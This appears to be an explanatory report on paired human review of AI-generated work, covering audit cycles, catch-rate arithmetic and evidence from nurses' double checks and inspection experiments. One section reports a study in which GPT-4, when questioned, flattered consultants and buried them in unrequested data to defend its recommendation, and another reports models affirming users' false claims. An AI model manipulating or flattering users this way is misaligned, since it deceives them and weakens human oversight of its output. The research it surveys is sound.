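# Reviewing AI-generated work in pairs: one person prompts, another audits

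## The prompt-response-audit cycle with one person and with two

In paired review of AI-generated work, one person (the prompter) gives an AI system a written request, or prompt, and a different person (the auditor) checks the resulting draft before anyone uses it. The draft may be a report, a spreadsheet formula, a piece of code, a legal letter or anything else an AI system can produce from a prompt. An audit here means a systematic human check of one piece of AI output against what the prompter wanted, not a financial audit.

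Usually one person both prompts and audits. In *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026), a study of software tutorial writers, participants did all their checking outside the chat window because chat interfaces didn't support it. They checked rigorously because they held themselves responsible for the final product, and checking took up much of the time they saved on drafting.

Some people bring in a second reader without planning to. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studies how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI systems. In about 30 of its posts (19.6%), someone had asked an AI system a legal question and then taken the answer to Reddit for other people to correct or confirm.

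### The cycle with one person

A one-day workshop inside Microsoft in May 2023 led to a paper that October, in which Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, describe the one-person arrangement as a prompt-response-audit cycle:

1. **Prompt.** The user has an intent, meaning whatever the work is supposed to achieve, and writes a prompt to express it.
2. **Response.** The AI system generates a response, sometimes with the help of other software, and often with a warning that it may contain errors.
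3. **Audit.** The user evaluates the response against the intent, then accepts it or goes round again.

The audit can have three outcomes, sometimes more than one at once. If the user judges that the response meets their intent, the cycle ends. If the response contains a mistake, given that intent, the user fixes it by hand or writes a new prompt. Sometimes the response is fine, but reading it makes the user realise that they asked for the wrong thing. They then have to change the intent, and usually the prompt too.

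Gordon and colleagues define a mistake as any part of the response that doesn't match the user's intent. By this definition, mistakes include a summary that leaves out an important point, bad arithmetic, and a picture of a hand with six fingers. The same sentence could be a mistake in one task but not in another. They also allow that the standard may be objective, such as whether the items in a budget add up to the total, or subjective to the user, such as how a slide should look. A subjective standard causes little trouble when the user audits the response, but it is harder for someone else to apply.

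Auditing AI output is hard even for a user working alone. AI errors have no motive to reconstruct, whereas someone checking a human author's summary has some idea of what the author was trying to do and of the mistakes people tend to make. After finding a mistake, the user still has to work out whether the system misinterpreted the request or interpreted it correctly but carried it out badly, because that affects whether to rewrite the prompt, fix the output or stop using the tool for that task.

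### What "co-audit" means

Gordon and colleagues coined "co-audit" for any audit in which software helps the person who is checking. The software does not have to use AI, so an ordinary debugger for spreadsheet formulas qualifies. They present co-audit as the counterpart of prompt engineering, which helps people write the request.

The "co" in "co-audit" refers to the tool, so a person working alone with checking software is doing co-audit, but two people checking a printout by hand are not. The paper considers and rejects a definition in which a human and an AI system audit their work together as partners, because such metaphors may mislead people about what the software is. Huizinga, Gordon and Negreanu (2023), in *Abstracts*, a Microsoft Research podcast, say that people who use these tools will still miss some mistakes and will start to ignore a tool that warns them too often.

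Co-audit also differs from auditing an AI system as a whole, because it checks one response that somebody wants to use. In an algorithmic audit, an organisation checks whether the way it built and deployed a system meets its ethical standards. A benchmark scores a system over a large set of tasks. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes system-level work in which an auditor tries prompts that may draw harmful output, inspects the responses and reports the failures. Software then combines the reports from many sessions so that practitioners can decide which findings deserve attention. A system that does very well in such an audit could still give the wrong quarter's revenue in a particular brief.

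### What the 2023 paper proposes for two people

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle revolves around a single user, but they discuss involving more people in two short passages. In their list of the ways co-audit needs vary, under "collaboration", they suggest that two or more people could work together during the audit step. They also suggest that a tool could enlist a co-worker, either a local colleague or a remote gig worker, to help inspect or repair the response, and they mention Find-Fix-Verify, an existing scheme for dividing such work among gig workers. In the eighth of their ten design principles, they recommend involving two or more humans. For example, one user may start the generation of an output while a different user helps to co-audit it.

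The principles came from discussions at and after the workshop, and the paper reports no two-person tool or experiment. It also doesn't specify what the first person should tell the second, or what should happen when the second finds a problem.

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes the roles in more detail, though it is also an untested proposal. Celik and Al-Hashimi worry that in scientific research, AI systems produce claims faster than experts can evaluate them. Researchers then build on unexamined claims, and the checking still to be done is the "verification debt" of the title. They compare a lone researcher who works with AI agents to a doctoral student who works with AI agents and a supervisor. The lone researcher should send anything outside their own expertise to a suitable reviewer, and hold back the decisions that depend on it until the review is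 complete. The student has to understand and defend the work, while the supervisor oversees both the student's development and the AI system's contributions.

### The cycle redrawn for two people

With one person, the intent never has to leave that person's head. The prompt may state only half of it, and the user fills in the rest while reading the draft. With two people the intent is in one head and the audit takes place in another, so the cycle needs two more steps:

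1. The prompter forms an intent and writes a prompt.
2. The AI system generates a draft.
3. **Handoff.** The prompter passes the draft to the auditor, with whatever information goes with it.
4. The auditor checks the draft against the intent as the prompter has stated it.
5. **Return of findings.** The auditor tells the prompter what the audit turned up.
6. The prompter accepts the draft, gets it repaired, or rethinks the intent and starts again.

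This weakens the audit's conclusion from "satisfied, given the intent" to "satisfied, given what I was told". The auditor can still find mistakes, but only by checking the work against the stated intent. The third finding, that the prompter asked for the wrong thing, is affected most, because an auditor may well suspect it but usually cannot settle it alone and has to ask the prompter. But a supervisor who set the task, or the client who will use the result, has some authority over the intent and can say outright that it was wrong.

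Gordon and colleagues, writing about one user and a machine, note that when one person gives another a task and the second misunderstands it, the two sort it out between themselves. Generative AI invites people to phrase requests as they would to a colleague, but leaves them without a colleague to help resolve misunderstandings. Paired review brings a colleague back into the process, but one who neither received the original request nor wrote the draft.

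### One market brief, checked both ways

In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who have the same AI model and the same job. They must each produce a one-page brief on three companies, using figures from the companies' filings, which would take an hour and a half without AI. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. In Lijo's view, the second analyst has saved nothing yet, and has only borrowed the twenty-eight-minute difference from whoever eventually finds the two errors.

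Both of those analysts work alone. For a later experiment, Lijo made the brief concrete by specifying nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) for each of three companies in the quarter ending June 30, 2026. All nine come from the quarterly reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Suppose an analyst wants this brief for a client who is deciding which of the three companies is in the best shape. The analyst writes the prompt, gets the draft and checks it against the filings. One revenue figure covers six months instead of the quarter the analyst wanted, because the company's report prints the quarter and the year to date side by side. The analyst corrects it, then notices that another company makes most of its sales in December. After reconsidering what the client is trying to decide, the analyst realizes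 that a single summer quarter was the wrong period to ask for, and requests a full year in the next prompt. Within a few minutes, the analyst has found an error in the draft and a flaw in the original request, without explaining either to anyone.

Now suppose the analyst hands the draft to a colleague, with a note giving the quarter and the client's question. The colleague should catch the six-month figure about as easily as the analyst did. But if the draft arrives with no note and the column is just labeled "Revenue", the colleague will find that number in the right row of the filing and may well mark it correct. The December problem is harder, even with the note. The colleague may notice it but can't know whether the client has already accounted for it or has some reason to care about this quarter. The colleague should therefore report the wrong figure as an error and the December sales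 as a question for the analyst.

Errors of the six-month kind occur in practice. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked each of ten open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, 1,000 questions about company filings. Every answer had to quote the passage it came from, and a program checked that the quotation was genuine and contained the number. In the simplest setup, 944 of the 10,000 answers gave a wrong value but passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, and 30% took a figure from the correct line but the wrong period or column. An auditor who only confirms that the number appears in the filing is repeating the program's check and will miss the same errors.

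*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions on the same sort of filings, also has error categories for wrong periods and wrong units, and a separate one for answers based on a misunderstanding of the question. An auditor who has never seen the question has little chance of spotting that last kind of error.

Stronger models make far fewer of these errors. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5, which drafted Lijo's briefs, made none in 140 briefs. To control the error rate, Lijo planted the wrong figures that the experiment's reviewers had to find.

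### Catch rates, escaped errors and independence

A checker's catch rate is the share of the errors in a piece of work that the checker finds. An auditor who finds three of the four wrong figures in a brief has a catch rate of 75% on that brief. If the fourth is still there when the client reads the brief, it is an escaped error.

The two quantities are connected. In Lijo's model of checking, a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a checker finds an error that is there with probability *s*. The share of drafts that go out with an error is then

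*q* × (1 − *s*).

So a low number of escaped errors may reflect a careful auditor, or it may just mean that the drafts were good.

How much a second checker helps depends partly on whether the two checks are independent, meaning that one checker missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. If they are, the share that escapes both is *q* × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two catch rates. Suppose 30 briefs in 100 contain a wrong figure, and the prompter and the auditor each catch half. The prompter's check leaves 15 bad briefs, and an independent audit leaves 7 or 8. But if the auditor misses exactly the errors that the prompter missed, perhaps because those figures look plausible to everyone, all 15 still go out. Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between.

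Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can affect either member of the pair. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Both measures were self-reported, and the association between them doesn't show that confidence caused the lower effort.

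Lijo's experiment could isolate the cause, but its reviewers were AI systems, and Lijo warns that the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked drafts of which 30% contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

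### Older forms of the second check

Banks, publishers and software teams separated doing work from checking it long before generative AI. Under a bank's maker-checker rule, one employee enters a transaction and another approves it. Conventus Law (2020) describes the broader "four eyes principle", which says that someone competent, with appropriate authority, must check any activity that carries material risk, and should look at the supporting documents and question unusual items before approving. Publishers have editors, and some also employ fact-checkers who go back to the author's sources.

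The closest relative of the two-person cycle is probably the formal software inspection, which already includes a handoff and a return of findings. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set it out with defined roles for the participants. In the version taught in *Inspections Walkthroughs* (Easterbrook, 2001), the inspectors study the materials individually, then meet to note problems but not to solve them. The author makes the repairs, and a moderator confirms that they are complete. In NASA's software handbook, the author prepares the work to meet set entrance criteria before an inspection.

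In a code inspection, the programmer wrote the code and can normally say why a given line is there. A prompter can explain what the brief is for but may not know why the third revenue figure is what it is, since no person chose it. The auditor can therefore ask the prompter about the intent, but has to check the figures against the filings.

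## What the prompter misses and what a second reader lacks

The prompter can open the filings too, and in some ways is the better person to do it, because they already know what the brief is for. Involving a second reader makes sense only if that reader would catch errors that prompters miss in their own drafts. Some evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that they would, but there is also evidence that second readers have weaknesses that prompters don't.

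### Challenging the AI system inside the chat

The quickest way to check a doubtful answer is to ask the AI system about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes what happened when management consultants tried this. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees as they used GPT-4 on a business case. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged every exchange (4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant) and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into categories.

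When consultants questioned or disputed the recommendation, the replies escalated in three stages:

1. GPT-4 repeated its recommendation more forcefully, with a flood of statistics and other information in support.
2. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, without changing the recommendation.
3. If the questions continued, it drew on a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its credibility, restatements of its logic and attempts at rapport.

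Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion, then said the consultant hadn't provided financial data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also contained large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, enough to overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of participants as 244, while Walsh gives 72. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so 244 may be everyone who did the task, but neither Stackpole nor Walsh explains the difference.

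The study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote under questioning, but weaker evidence that the questioning failed as a check. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation, and mentions no comparison group that checked the same output another way. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, tells Walsh that the whole practice of keeping a human in the loop is compromised. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model and one business case.

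Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, doubts that the case had a correct answer and notes that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's. The objection has some force, especially where a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestion and got the justification they requested. But it matters less to someone deciding how to check a draft, because even if GPT-4 was right not to change its answer, the consultant who challenged it mostly got more argument for the same answer and no independent evidence about the brands.

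The researchers recommend that companies train employees to recognise the tactics, have them ask for neutral, academic replies, and encourage them to check facts outside the chat. They also recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other AI systems' output. Walsh's list doesn't include a second human reader. It's reasonable to infer from the finding that one would help, because a colleague who never opens the chat never sees the escalating replies. But the prompter can still pass the AI's arguments on. A consultant whom GPT-4 has persuaded to choose the wrong brand will presumably put its best arguments into the recommendation, and may repeat them when a colleague objects.

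### Whether newer models do the same

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the BCG study with a current model. Research on later models has also found the opposite failure, in which the model gives in to a user who is wrong. *Study*, from University of Arizona News, reports on tests of seven models in long conversations. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, so most are newer than GPT-4 but none is current. When users kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another.

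Four of the seven corrected their errors every time the researchers gave them a second chance. That result alone doesn't justify challenging the model, because a model that always revises its answer when challenged would also correct every error, while spoiling the answers that were right. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) therefore examines how models respond to both valid and misleading corrections.

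Challenging a model is only informative if it responds differently when it is wrong from when it is right. If it defends every answer, as GPT-4 tended to in the BCG study, or abandons every answer, the prompter can't judge an answer by whether the model stands by it and has to check something else, such as the filing. A second reader who has the filing but not the chat has little choice but to start with the filing.

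Newer AI systems show no sign of being less persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. Much of the advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

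None of these systems was defending its own draft, so the experiments don't show that current models do what GPT-4 did. They do suggest that flooding a user with information persuades them. A finished brief at least has a fixed length, and its reader can look something up without a new argument arriving.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in the pilot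 studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

This reluctance is not universal, since the BCG consultants did argue back, and arguing about exercise is different from checking a revenue figure. But if the effect carries over, it favours a conversation between two people. An auditor who doubts the draft can raise that with the prompter, and it seems possible to change the prompter's mind.

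### Judging one's own work

Even a prompter who stays out of the chat may read the draft too generously. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems, supposedly by other participants, but one of the arguments was their own.

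Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected it. They did so more often when their answer was invalid than when it was valid, so they weren't just being contrary. Thinking that the argument was someone else's made them better at telling good reasoning from bad.

This is probably the best experimental reason to have someone else check the work, but it concerns arguments that people had written themselves, and the prompter of a market brief didn't write it. Whether the result applies depends on whether prompters treat an AI draft as their own work or as someone else's.

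*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2024) examined this sense of ownership in two studies with 30 and 96 participants. People generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text an AI had written for them, but they also avoided publicly crediting the AI. Their sense of ownership grew with their influence over the text.

Together, the two papers suggest that the risk depends on how the prompter worked. Someone who typed one line and got back a page may read it almost as critically as a colleague would, but someone who spent an afternoon and sixty prompts shaping a recommendation has put much more of their own thinking into it and is more likely to go easy on it. This is a guess, because Draxler and colleagues measured feelings of ownership, not whether anyone caught errors. The auditor may also be less sceptical than the participants in the 2016 experiments,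 who believed they were judging another person's reasoning. An auditor knows that a machine produced the draft, and may question it less if they trust the machine.

### What a second reader doesn't have

The long conversation may mislead the prompter, but it is also where the prompter learns most about the draft. Over about sixty prompts, a BCG consultant might rule out a brand for a good reason, ask for a different measure of profit, or notice a wrong number and have GPT-4 correct it. A colleague who receives only the recommendation has no record of any of this.

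Companies often publish an "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out costs they regard as unusual, next to the one that follows standard accounting rules. In the market brief, the AI system might use the adjusted margin in its first version, and the prompter might reject it and ask for the standard one. An auditor who doesn't know this may find the adjusted figure in a press release and report the correct draft as wrong. Or the AI system may return to the adjusted margin during a later change. The prompter will probably recognise the mistake, having corrected it before, but the auditor may find the same number in the press release and pass it.

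The auditor may also lack the sources. Anyone can look up a company's filings, but the prompter may have pasted in a client's email, meeting notes or an internal forecast. Without these, the auditor can judge whether a claim sounds right and fits the rest of the draft, but can't check it. A smoothly written draft makes this worse because the auditor can't tell from reading it that a source is missing.

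An experiment in medicine gives some support for the value of context. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not. Radiologists reading an X-ray are not auditing a draft, but they resemble auditors in that someone else ordered the work and part of what they need to know isn't in the image.

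### Why the radiologists gained nothing from the AI system

Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, which summarises a discussion with Alex Moehring, reports that the AI system alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. Yet radiologists with access to it did about as well on average as those without.

They weren't ignoring the AI system, because their assessments changed when they saw its predictions. Moehring gives two reasons why seeing the predictions didn't help. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they didn't allow for how often they and the AI system were looking at the same information.

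A small calculation shows why the shared information matters. Suppose that half of the patients in some group have a disease, and that a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist 60% confident that a particular patient has it. The AI system also gives 60%. If the two estimates came from separate evidence, the odds would multiply:

(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 2.25

If a radiologist and an AI system, starting from even odds, each judge a scan 60% likely to show disease, and their evidence is independent, the combined probability is about 69% (odds of 2.25 to 1). If both are responding to the same shadow, it is still about 60%, and a radiologist who treats the AI system's judgment as independent evidence becomes overconfident. According to Moehring, a slightly weaker AI system that uses different information from the radiologist can sometimes make a better partner than a stronger one.

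The same applies when a prompter and an auditor both find the draft's explanation of a company's growth convincing. The auditor's opinion adds more if they have read the filing and seen something the prompter hasn't.

### Cognitive surrender

The radiologists relied too little on the AI system, but people without that kind of expertise can rely on it too much. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately giving part of a task to a tool such as a calculator.

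They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 participants in all. The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions unaided, and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, in random order and always with a short explanation. Participants with access opened the chat on a little over half of the questions and were free to give any final answer.

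Participants without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct, but only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which was worse than having no assistant. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

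In the second experiment, some participants had at most 30 seconds to answer each question. In the third, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The column for questions without AI covers all participants, each of whom answered one such question. The other two columns cover only those who opened the chat on at least two questions.

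| Condition | Without AI | Frequent users, AI right | Frequent users, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Among participants who consulted the assistant, payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. If 30 in 100 market briefs contained a wrong figure, reviewers who rejected bad briefs at those rates would let 24 through at the lower rate and about 17 at the higher one.

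There are reasons to think that an auditor would do better than this. The wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of unaided, so the AI system's mistake and the participant's own intuition often coincided. There was also no filing to look at. The job was to answer the question, whereas an auditor's job is to find fault with an answer. And people chose when to open the chat, so the follow rates may come disproportionately from people who were stuck. (This last point doesn't affect the gap between 45.8% and 31.5%, because Shaw and Nave decided at random who had access.)

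On the other hand, an auditor can't avoid seeing the AI system's answer, because it's in the draft. The errors that most need an audit may well resemble the ones in these puzzles, since obvious errors have probably already been removed.

Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the assistant themselves, so they were closer to prompters than to auditors. The results show how readily a person can accept a machine's wrong answer, but not whether someone who hadn't asked the question would accept it less readily. In the first two experiments, participants with greater trust in AI tended to accept more wrong answers, so a second reader who trusts the system as much as the prompter does may make similar mistakes.

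The incentives are also likely to be weaker at work. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so scepticism paid off often, and the feedback was immediate. Gérard Cachon, who took part in the same discussion as Moehring, argues that inspection becomes harder to motivate as AI systems improve, because workers can see that a careful review will rarely find anything. As a simple version of the argument, suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus *b* for each error found. Careful checking takes effort that the reviewer values at *c*. With *q* again the share of drafts that contain an error and *s* the reviewer's catch rate, checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

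*q* × *s* × *b* > *c*

If the effort is worth $9 and *s* is 0.75, a bonus of just over $40 is enough when 30% of drafts contain an error. When only 3% do, the bonus has to be just over $400. Adding a second reader doesn't change this calculation, because they check the same drafts.

### The missing direct comparison

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether another person checks an AI draft better than its prompter does. It would randomly assign each draft to be checked by its prompter or by someone else. The 2016 experiments on arguments compared people's own work with other people's, but no AI system was involved. The BCG consultants and Shaw and Nave's participants used AI systems, but nobody else checked the output.

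For the experiment to be fair, the researchers would have to plant errors in the draft after the prompter had finished with it, or have both people check the AI system's first response. A prompter will often have fixed some errors before calling the draft finished, so the errors that remain are the ones the prompter missed. Counting only those would make almost any other reader look good.

Two groups of outside readers would also help, one with only the draft and the other with the prompter's intent and sources as well. Comparing these groups would show how much the missing context matters, and comparing the better-informed group with the prompters would show how much it helps not to have prompted the draft. All the groups should have the same time and pay, and each person should check alone, since how many errors two people catch between them is a separate question.

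The better reviewer may depend on the type of error. A second reader is probably more likely to catch weak reasoning that the prompter has spent an hour helping to build. The prompter should be better at noticing where the draft has drifted from what the client needs. The two may be about equally likely to catch a wrong revenue figure.

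## How many more errors a second checker catches

The prompter can still check a draft that a colleague will audit, so many drafts get two checks instead of one. Experiments with pairs of nurses, inspectors and researchers give some idea of how many more errors the second check catches, though few involved generative AI.

### Twenty errors and two checkers

Take a draft with 20 errors and a checker with a catch rate of 60%. On average the checker finds 12 errors and leaves 8. A second checker with the same catch rate then goes through the same draft. If the two checks are independent, the second checker misses 40% of those 8 errors, just as they would miss 40% of any others, and the number still in the draft is

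20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2

The pair has caught 84% of the errors, and the second checker has removed nearly five that would otherwise have escaped.

That is an optimistic case. Some errors are hard for everybody, so the second checker will probably do worse on the errors that the first one missed. To put a number on the overlap, score each error 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if they catch it, then take the correlation between the two checkers' scores. With equal catch rates, a correlation of 0 means that the checks are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that both people miss exactly the same errors. If each checker misses a share *m* of the errors and the correlation is *r*, the chance that both miss a given error is

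*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The *m*² is the chance for independent checks. If both people missed exactly the same errors, the chance would be *m*, which is larger by *m* − *m*², or *m* × (1 − *m*). The correlation determines how much of that difference to add. With *m* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, the chance is

0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28

and the pair leaves 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 errors. The second checker has found only 2.4 of the remaining 8, a catch rate of 30% on those errors, despite being exactly as good as the first.

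The checkers don't have to talk to each other for this to happen. Suppose 10 of the errors are easy, so that anyone catches them 90% of the time, and 10 are hard, so that anyone catches them 30% of the time. Each checker still averages 60%. Two people working in separate buildings would both miss an average of 0.1 of the easy errors (10 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 4.9 of the hard ones (10 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 5 in all. Keeping checkers apart stops them from influencing each other, but the hard errors are still hard for both of them to catch.

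The calculation so far assumes that people check as carefully in a pair as they do alone, but they may put less effort into a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing. Two independent checkers would leave 8 errors between them, as many as the original checker left alone, if each had a miss rate *m* such that *m*² = 0.4, which makes *m* about 0.63. Loafing would therefore cancel the benefit of a second checker if it lowered both catch rates from 60% to about 37%.

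A fall in each checker's catch rate from 60% to 37% would take a lot of loafing. But if the checkers' misses are also correlated at 0.5, a fall to about 48% is enough to cancel the gain from adding a second checker, and a manager would have trouble noticing a drop that small without measuring it.

### Two nurses checking the same medicine

Much of the evidence on real pairs comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a medicine before a patient receives it. The nurse compares the medicine with a written order, as an auditor compares a figure with a filing. This evidence applies to AI-generated work only by analogy, since no AI system prepared the dose.

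The most direct test is *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial from March 2026 with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 simulations, two nurses spent two hours giving sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. For some sets the nurses checked alone, and for others both checked each dose separately. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs caught 77.7% and took about five minutes longer per set.

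Two independent checkers who each caught 66.3% of errors would together have caught 88.6%. If overlapping misses explain the whole shortfall, the correlation between the two checkers' misses was about 0.49, very close to the made-up figure in the example above. But the trial also found loafing, so overlap probably doesn't explain all of it.

The results by experience are more informative than the average. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors when checking alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overlap in the errors two nurses miss cannot make a pair worse than one nurse, because two nurses who missed exactly the same errors would still have caught 73.0%. So if the fall was real, the junior nurses must have checked less well when they knew that someone else was checking. The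 researchers measured this directly by comparing how nurses performed alone and as the first of two checkers. Junior nurses' detection was 26% higher when they checked alone.

The trial is a reason to doubt that a partner will make up for a junior employee well enough to make the pair safe, at least if we don't know how the junior employee behaves when somebody senior is also checking.

An earlier trial found a larger improvement. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks by nurses in a simulated emergency. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, reports the results in *Independent Double Checks*. Single checkers noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs noticed it every time. Single checkers noticed errors in a weight-based dose 9% of the time and pairs 33%,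 though a literature review by NursingCenter (2019) reports that this improvement wasn't statistically significant. A checker can spot a wrong vial by reading the label but has to redo the calculation to find a wrong dose, and two out of three pairs evidently either skipped the calculation or got it wrong.

Results from working wards are less encouraging. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did some sort of double check for more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result.

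Where policy required nurses to double-check a dose, doing so was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Where double-checking was optional, nurses did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check better when they have decided for themselves that a check is worth doing, or nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful to begin with.

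The ward study is therefore strong evidence of how people follow a double-checking rule in practice, but it can't show whether independent checks work, because there were hardly any to observe. The older research has the same gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

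### Inspectors who know that someone else is looking

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of knowing about a partner from the effect of seeing the partner's results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search for the letter E in 320 grainy images made to resemble mammograms. Only 10% of the images contained an E, and the similar-looking letter F served as a decoy.

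In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. The computers weren't connected, so nobody saw a partner's marks, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards. Team members spent about as long on each image as people working alone, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, with three per pair over the whole experiment against 1.6 per solo inspector. In an audit, somebody has to go back to the filing to check each false alarm.

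The table compares these results with the two trials of nurses. The middle column shows what two independent checkers would catch, given the single checker's rate. All figures are percentages of the errors or targets present.

| Pairs | One checker | Two, if independent | Two, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, all nurses | 66.3 | 88.6 | 77.7 |
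| Same trial, experienced nurses | 63.2 | 86.5 | 82.5 |
| Same trial, early-career nurses | 73.0 | 92.7 | 67.0 |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 54 | 79 | 100 |
| Douglass and colleagues, weight-based dose | 9 | 17 | 33 |
| Cymek, no marks passed on | 39.8 | 63.7 | 70.9 |

Three of the six observed figures are higher than expected if the two checkers caught errors independently. This can happen if people try harder with a partner, or if one nurse's remark prompts the other to look again. In Cymek's experiment, the first and second inspectors each found slightly more targets than the solo inspectors did, but with only about 20 people in a group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

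The left-hand column is also a flawed comparison for a pair, because Cymek's pairs spent 15.3 seconds on each image between them, while solo inspectors spent 8.0. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time rather than the extra person. A fairer comparison would be one inspector who checks every image twice, but neither Cymek nor the nursing trials included this.

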